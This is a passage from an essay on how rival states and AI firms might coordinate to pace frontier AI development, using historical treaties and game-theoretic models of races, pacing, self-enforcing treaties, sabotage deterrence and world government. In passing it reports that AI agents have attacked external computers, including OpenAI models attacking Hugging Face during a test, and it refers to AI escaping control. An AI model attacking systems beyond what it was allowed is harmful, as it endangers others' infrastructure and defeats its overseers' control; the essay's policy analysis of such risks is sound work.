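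One of those conditions was close to fail-safe design. For riskier experiments, researchers were to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory even if nobody noticed an escape. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss bred such a strain, which was safer but slow and awkward to work with, so it carried a safety tax. The American government relaxed its rules within a few years, when the experiments proved less dangerous than feared.

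Asilomar shows that competing scientists can agree to delay their research. But most of them worked at universities, published their results and depended on public money that the government could withhold, and there was hardly any biotechnology industry yet. The meeting also left biological weapons off the agenda, while Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, was starting to use the same techniques in secret.

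### How well the comparison fits AI

AI is easier to control than some of these technologies in that only a handful of companies, most of them in two countries, build the most advanced models. That is closer to the small number of CFC producers or nuclear superpowers than to the thousands of laboratories that can grow bacteria. This advantage may not last if cheaper training lets many others catch up.

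AI is harder to restrict because it is privately owned and commercially valuable. Governments owned the nuclear weapons they negotiated over, and nobody lost customers when they reduced their stockpiles. Private companies made CFCs, but DuPont could stop making them and sell substitutes to the same customers. For OpenAI or Anthropic, advanced AI is the whole business. They can replace a less reliable model with a more reliable one, so an incentive like DuPont's could encourage safety features that customers value, but it would not encourage them to stop developing more capable models.

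AI is also developing much faster than diplomacy has moved in the past. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles 26 years after the Baruch Plan, and the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the warning about CFCs. By Amodei's account, the leading American AI companies are a few months apart, which is about as long as the three months' notice a state must give before leaving the Biological Weapons Convention.

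How much outsiders can see depends on the kind of AI work. Satellites can spot large data centres, much as they could count missile silos. A model that a developer uses only internally is easier to hide, like Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. AI has no equivalent of CFCs, which drift across borders, so anyone with the right instruments can measure a country's compliance.

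The warnings from AI may also be less visible. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* observes that the world saw nuclear weapons destroy cities before it tried to control them, and that future technologies may not give such a visible example in advance. The ozone hole was also easy to show on a map. AI agents have already attacked external computers, but nobody has seen the disaster people fear most.

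Rivals have sometimes shared safety devices without a treaty. In the 1960s, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, coded locks that keep anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who draws on successes and failures in nuclear safety cooperation to ask whether states could share "Permissive Action Links for AI". A state is safer when its rival's weapons are harder to set off by accident, and it would also be safer if its rival could shut down AI systems more reliably. This is probably the most encouraging nuclear example for fail-safe AI, because sharing safety devices doesn't require anyone to develop the technology more slowly.

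### The technologies we survived

Lessons from history may be too optimistic because people can study only the dangers they survived. The absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk was small. If the risk had been 0.1 percent a year since 1962, the world would have had a 94 percent chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war. At 1 percent a year, the chance would still have been 53 percent. It is even harder to say how much treaties contributed to our survival.

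People also remember treaties better than failed talks, because most failed talks have no name, secretariat or anniversaries. The Baruch Plan is still remembered because its subject was so important. A list of treaties also contains too many easy ones, for the reason Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave.

But quiet restraint is also easy to forget, such as when Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea stopped working towards nuclear weapons. Failures attract attention too, which is one reason Biopreparat is better known than the many countries that seem to have kept the ban on biological weapons. The bias in what people remember may therefore not point clearly in one direction, as the bias towards survivors does.

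The four cases bear on the six premises as follows, with the number of each premise in brackets:

| Case | Premises it supports | Premises it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No authority could enforce a deal (3), and neither side trusted the other enough to go first (4) | None clearly |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Rivals couldn't check each other (4), and one party's violation undermined the ban (6) | Safety is costly (1), since the United States gave up its weapons fairly cheaply |
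| Nuclear agreements | Safety has to last (6), and several important limits have lapsed | Rivals can't check each other (4), since satellites made some limits easy to verify |
| Montreal Protocol | Safety has to last (6), and monitoring is now shrinking | Safety is costly (1), others get the benefit (2), nobody can enforce agreements (3), rivals can't check each other (4) and leaders neglect the future (5) |

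## How rivals can restrain each other without a world government

The countries that protected the ozone layer had no government above them, but they could refuse to trade with anyone who stayed out of their agreement. Rivals who expect to keep dealing with each other have a simpler punishment, because they can stop cooperating.

### Restraint that pays because the game repeats

The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this idea for *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited experts to submit computer programs that played a prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. One of the simplest entries, Tit for Tat, won both of his tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Tit for Tat can't outscore its opponent in a match, but it came first overall because it got so many other programs to cooperate.

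Suppose two states agree to pause AI development, and each threatens to race forever if it catches the other racing. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state gets T = 5 for racing alone, R = 3 when both pause and P = 1 when both race. Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. If it keeps the agreement, it gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). If it cheats, it gets T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). It has no reason to cheat as long as

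δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Here the right-hand side is 2/4, so a state will keep the agreement if it gives the next round at least half the weight of this one. That weight, δ, depends on the state's patience and on the chance of a next round. A state that discounts by 5 percent a round, and thinks each round has a 10 percent chance of being the last, has a δ of about 0.86.

Slow detection weakens the threat of retaliation. If one side can cheat for k rounds before its rival responds, the threat deters cheating only if δ^k is at least one half. With a δ of 0.9, the threat is enough if the response comes after six rounds, but not if it comes after seven.

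Oye adds that a state must be able to respond in kind as well as recognise cheating. Arms makers, for example, tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival has cancelled its own. Under permanent retaliation, one false alarm ends the agreement. Tit for Tat is milder, but a single mistake can still trap two states using it in a cycle of retaliation, so a somewhat more forgiving strategy is probably better where the evidence is poor.

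The formula assumes that every round offers the same payoffs, but Oye points out that this is often untrue between states. A government that raises its military budget this year will face much the same choice next year, whereas a successful surprise attack changes what the victim can do afterwards.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the first round of cheating might give a state a lead large enough to get 5 in every later round, whatever its rival does. Keeping the agreement is worth 30. Cheating is worth only 14 with no chance of such a lead, but more than 30 if the chance is above 44 percent. Greater patience hardly helps, because a patient state also puts more value on a permanent victory. However patient the two states are, cheating is worth more than keeping the agreement once the chance of a decisive lead is above one half.

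Repeated play therefore works best if AI advances in many steps, none of which decides the contest. Negotiators can help by dividing a commitment into smaller ones. Two states that pause for three months at a time, and renew only after checking that the other has complied, risk less each round than two that promise to pause for five years.

States can also punish cheating on one issue by retaliating on another. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), stress that reciprocity's success depends on links between issues and on the institutions in which states negotiate. The United States could, for instance, answer a Chinese violation on AI with tariffs. But such links also let a quarrel over tariffs damage cooperation on AI.

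### A race with a safety threshold

Twelve days after Amodei called for pacing, the economists Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), which models when profit-seeking firms would pace themselves. In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A year of racing adds 1 to a firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in society's preparedness, rises by g a year, where g is between 0 and 1.

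A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It could happen at any time then, and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is roughly the chance per year of such a disaster. It may rise as the more capable firm moves further above the threshold, but in the simplest case it is constant.

Each firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's increases. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

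If both firms start at the threshold and pace along it, their profits grow by g(α − β) a year without any risk. If both race, their profits grow by α − β a year, but they may lose everything. For each dollar of current yearly profit, the two paths are worth:

- pacing together: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- racing together: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more than racing when the hazard λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). If the discount rate r is 0.10, α − β is 0.05 and g is 0.5, pacing is worth 13.3 years of current profit. Racing is worth 16.7 years at a hazard of 1 percent and 10 years at 5 percent, and the two are equal at 2.5 percent. The discount rate does not affect this threshold, but if the hazard rises during the race, patient firms have more reason to pace than impatient ones.

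Pacing also has to survive each firm's temptation to race, and the model produces three regions:

| Constant hazard | What can last | With α = 0.08 and β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 2.5% |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing | 2.5% to 4% |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 4% |

In the lowest region, a firm that abandons pacing does at least as well as if both firms raced. Its profits are no lower, and it faces the same risk, because the risk depends only on the leading firm's capability. Since firms do better when both race than when both pace, promises to pace can't last.

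In the middle region, both firms would rather pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. If its rival keeps racing, the danger remains and the slower firm earns less. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused, and Amodei agreed. Firms in this region would give the same answer, but giving it commits them to little because nobody expects every competitor to pause.

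Above the upper limit, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. With α = 0.08 and g = 0.5, pacing for a year instead of racing costs the leader about 4 percent of its later profits but spares it a year of risk, which is worthwhile if the hazard is above 4 percent. The firm gains this way only while it is ahead, because once its rival catches up, the rival's capability determines the risk.

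### What makes pacing stable

In this model's pacing strategy, the laggard races until it catches up, while the leader chooses when to slow down and wait for it. They then advance together. A laggard that races may still be cooperating, because slowing down would make the leader less willing to wait.

If both firms have already passed the threshold, they pause until safety catches up only if the wait is short enough. With the figures above, they would accept a wait of up to about 1.2 years at a hazard of 3 percent and 4.6 years at 5 percent. If safety is further behind than that, they race, because they would lose too much growth by waiting while the danger continued. An agreement that would have worked earlier can therefore come too late.

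Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because firms have to give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, one limit falls from 2.5 to 1 percent and the other from 4 to 1.6 percent. Funding safety research can therefore help an agreement survive as well as make the systems safer.

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing. The threat is believable while the hazard is at or below the upper limit, because racing is then a firm's best response to a racing rival. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, so the best agreement for the firms may not be the safest one for everyone else.

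Secrecy makes all this harder. In another version of the model, a firm's new capabilities become visible only after a delay, when it deploys them. A cheating firm can then build a lead before its rival knows that it has to respond. The fiercer the competition for customers, the shorter the delay that pacing can survive. Applying the model's formulas to a hazard of 3 percent, and keeping α − β at 0.05, gives:

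| Own gain from racing (α) | Rival's loss (β) | Only pacing lasts above | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.03 | 4% | 5.2 years |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 7.5% | 1.4 years |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 15% | 6 months |
| 1.05 | 1.00 | 52.5% | 7 weeks |

In the last row, a year of racing nearly triples a firm's profits and cuts its rival's by 63 percent. The AI industry may be closer to this row than to the first. Pacing together is equally valuable in all four rows, so the difference comes entirely from how much firms can take from each other.

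Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by reporting on models before release. METR's work at Anthropic is a start, but an evaluator at one company can't reassure that company about its rivals.

This version of the model assumes that only deployed systems are dangerous, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. If hidden systems are dangerous too, a firm that races in secret takes on more risk itself, which might discourage it. It also endangers rivals who don't yet know there is a race.

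### Trusting a rival to stop

In the main model, firms can slow down and speed up again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which two firms can only stop for good, and the risk comes from further development, not from existing systems. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they never go beyond a certain level of capability. At that level, each firm knows that if it stops, the other will stop too.

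If the news travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. The same can happen if they don't trust each other. In the version of the model that examines trust, each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is low, the only equilibrium is to race until disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop at once or never stop. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

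Modest improvements in monitoring can at first make restraint less likely. At intermediate levels of trust, each firm may prefer to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

Both models simplify a good deal. They assume that there are only two firms and that each knows how the risk depends on capability. That knowledge matters because, in the September model, a firm that believed the hazard was 1 percent would race however much it trusted its rival. The models also assume that safety advances at a fixed speed regardless of what the firms do, although real AI companies carry out much of the safety research themselves. But the firms in these models care only about profit, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the people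 a disaster would kill.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

With more than two parties, each may hope the others will do the work. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines which treaties can survive when any country is free to leave. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose twenty countries can each take a safety measure that costs 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. If all twenty take it, each has a net gain of 50. Three countries acting together would each pay 10 to get 9, so they wouldn't do it, but four would each pay 10 to get 12. A treaty with four members is stable, because if one leaves, the other three stop taking the measure and the leaver loses its net gain of 2. If a treaty has five members, a country that leaves saves 10 and loses only 3, so it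 has a reason to leave. Four countries therefore take the measure and the other sixteen free ride.

If the benefit doubles to 6, two countries are enough to make the measure worthwhile, and the stable treaty shrinks from four members to two. Barrett concluded that such treaties attract many members mainly when they achieve little more than countries would have achieved on their own.

This is less discouraging for AI than for climate change because the United States and China host most frontier developers, so a treaty between the two may be enough. But leaving an AI treaty can also bring a competitive advantage. Each country gains 2 from the two-member treaty, so a country that expected to gain 3 from a head start before the other reacted would leave.

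Treaties can change these incentives. Barrett has long favoured trade restrictions against countries that don't join, like those in the Montreal Protocol, and technical standards that become more useful as more countries adopt them. The MARPOL treaty against pollution from ships required new oil tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks. As more ports insisted on separate tanks, a tanker without them became less useful to its owner.

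A shutdown standard for AI might spread in a similar way. If several large markets bought only systems that met it, developers would have reason to build all their systems to meet it. This demand would have less effect on models that developers never sell.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A shared danger may also keep a group cooperating, and is much more likely to do so if everyone knows where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students in Germany, who played a game in groups of ten without being told it was about climate.

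Each player could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost a large sum. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

In the basic version, players knew that their group needed 150 chips and that each of them would lose €15 if the group fell short. If the other nine bought 15 chips each, the tenth could avoid that loss by spending €6 on the last 15, and so had good reason to do the same. This made the game a kind of stag hunt. Eight of the ten groups reached the target, and in each of the other two, a single player broke a pledge.

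In another version, the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200. Between those limits, each extra chip lowered the risk by one percentage point. Including the usual €0.05, this was worth €0.20 to each player and €2 to the group, but the expensive chips cost €1. The game had become a prisoner's dilemma again. The table shows the results for all four versions, with ten groups in each:

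| What players didn't know | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 |
| Number of chips needed | 166 | 77 | 0 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 |

Players did no worse when they were uncertain about the size of the loss. But when they didn't know how many chips they needed, they proposed higher targets and bought about half as many chips. Most of them bought fewer than they had pledged, much as governments may endorse ambitious safety goals and then fall short of them.

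A small amount of uncertainty doesn't have to prevent cooperation. With the payoffs in this experiment, an expensive chip would still have been worth buying, for the buyer, if the uncertain range had been narrower than about 16 chips. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour changed sharply around a dividing line of this kind. In another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, groups did particularly badly when they didn't know the odds. Early signals of willingness to contribute helped.

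Nobody knows at what level of capability AI would escape control, and nobody can give reliable odds. This seriously weakens any agreement that relies only on fear of disaster. Better tests could narrow the uncertainty. Governments could also set a clear limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, and penalize crossing it. States would then know exactly what would trigger a penalty, even if the real danger began at a different level.

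The experiments may also be too pessimistic about AI. Players bought all their chips at once and couldn't respond to each other's choices. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* can respond to each other. A constant hazard in that model corresponds to a disaster threshold whose location nobody knows, and the firms can still stop in time if they see each other clearly enough.

### Deterrence by sabotage

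Another way to restrain a rival is to threaten its AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that a state trying to dominate others through AI would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, physically attack data centres. Because states would expect this response, the paper argues, none would try to dominate the others through AI.

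Such a threat can work without trust or a treaty. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is worth 5 and pausing together is worth 3. If successful sabotage would leave the racer with nothing, racing alone is worth less on average than pausing together when the sabotage has more than a 40 percent chance of success.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, though keeping it stable would require care. They want states to agree on how a confrontation would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside those centres. States have been tempted to strike early before. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

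*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) questions whether the threat would work. Deterrence needs clear limits that rivals can monitor, and a state that is able and willing to act when someone crosses them. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI becomes more capable gradually, so a state might not know when to strike. Large training runs may be fairly easy to disrupt at first, but as each side repairs the weaknesses its rival has used, there may be fewer ways left to disrupt them short of bombing.

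The main objection is that a threat meant to prevent a race might start a war. *Against racing to AGI* counts preventive war among the possible catastrophes of an AI race, although it doesn't rule out carefully designed deterrence. A state that feared sabotage would also have reason to hide its best projects, and secrecy makes pacing hard. Even if deterrence worked, it would only limit what states build, without giving anyone a reason to maintain the monitoring and shutdown systems of the AI they already had.

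### Allies who hold a lead

Amodei proposes starting with embedded evaluators, then coordinating among democracies, and then with authoritarian countries such as China. In his second essay, he proposes seeking Chinese cooperation on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In a policy paper about 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should keep it so they can shape the rules for AI.

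A lead gives the allies extra time for safety work. If they are twelve months ahead and halve their speed, a rival going at full speed catches up after two years. In that time the allies make progress that would normally take one year, so they gain twelve months for safety work. If they stop completely, the rival catches up after one year, and they gain the same twelve months. Without a wider agreement, the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants would therefore require a lead of a year or two.

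*America First*, a 2026 essay, claims that only the United States can produce a frontier model and asks whether it could therefore control the pace of AI development alone. This would avoid the hardest negotiations, at least for a time, because Congress could restrict American developers without China's consent, and allied governments could do the same at home. But when their lead runs out, the United States and its allies must either speed up again or reach an agreement with a rival that has caught up.

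Trying to preserve the lead may also make that agreement harder to reach. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticises Amodei for overlooking the security dilemma. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. China might respond with sabotage if Hendrycks and colleagues are right.

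In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader eventually lets the laggard catch up, and the two then advance together. Amodei, by contrast, wants to slow down without giving up the American lead. He might reply that an authoritarian state with superintelligence differs from a profit-making rival. That is reasonable, but Chinese leaders could make a similar argument about being permanently behind the United States.

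The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects instead that risks on this scale extend beyond a coalition's borders. It proposes that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks help set the standards for testing and reporting, and that a body with wider legitimacy certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

### The case for a global authority

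Nick Bostrom makes the general case for stronger global governance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been harmless or mixed, but one day people may draw a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines, for example, that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials.

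Bostrom argues that a world divided into competing states would struggle to survive such a discovery. When states have strong incentives to do something ruinous, he thinks the remedy is global governance that can reliably solve collective action problems. If a few individuals could cause the disaster, he argues, governments would also need to be extremely good at catching them beforehand, which might require surveillance of almost everyone.

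Such an authority would remove the third premise, that nobody can enforce agreements between states. It could require every developer to meet the same standards, so nobody would lose customers or military power by complying. It would also cover careless countries outside any alliance.

A world authority would be dangerous because nobody could restrain it. In a divided world, people can flee a tyranny, and its rivals may outlast it. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government would be more stable than earlier tyrannies because its subjects would have no freer or richer country to compare it with. AI could add to this stability by making surveillance cheap and by replacing soldiers and officials who might disobey. Bostrom recognises the danger and doesn't claim that his argument settles whether to create a world government.

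Whether division between states is more dangerous than a world government depends heavily on the size of each risk. Suppose division carries a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe each year, while a world government would remove that risk but have a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the cumulative risk from division exceeds the risk from world government after about 21 years. At 0.1 percent a year, it takes about 105 years. Nobody knows either figure, and a world government might also neglect its safeguards and so remove only part of the risk from division.

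Some alternatives to a world government also risk concentrating power. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state that alone possessed superintelligence could build an "unshakable totalitarian regime". A group of allies with a decisive lead could impose its will on countries that had never agreed to its authority, even if the allies were all democracies.

An agency with power over only the largest training runs would be less dangerous than a world government. Governments could limit its term, divide control of it among several countries, and deny it any powerful AI of its own. But it would need access to the most closely guarded projects in the world, and the United States and China would both have to accept it before it could restrain either.
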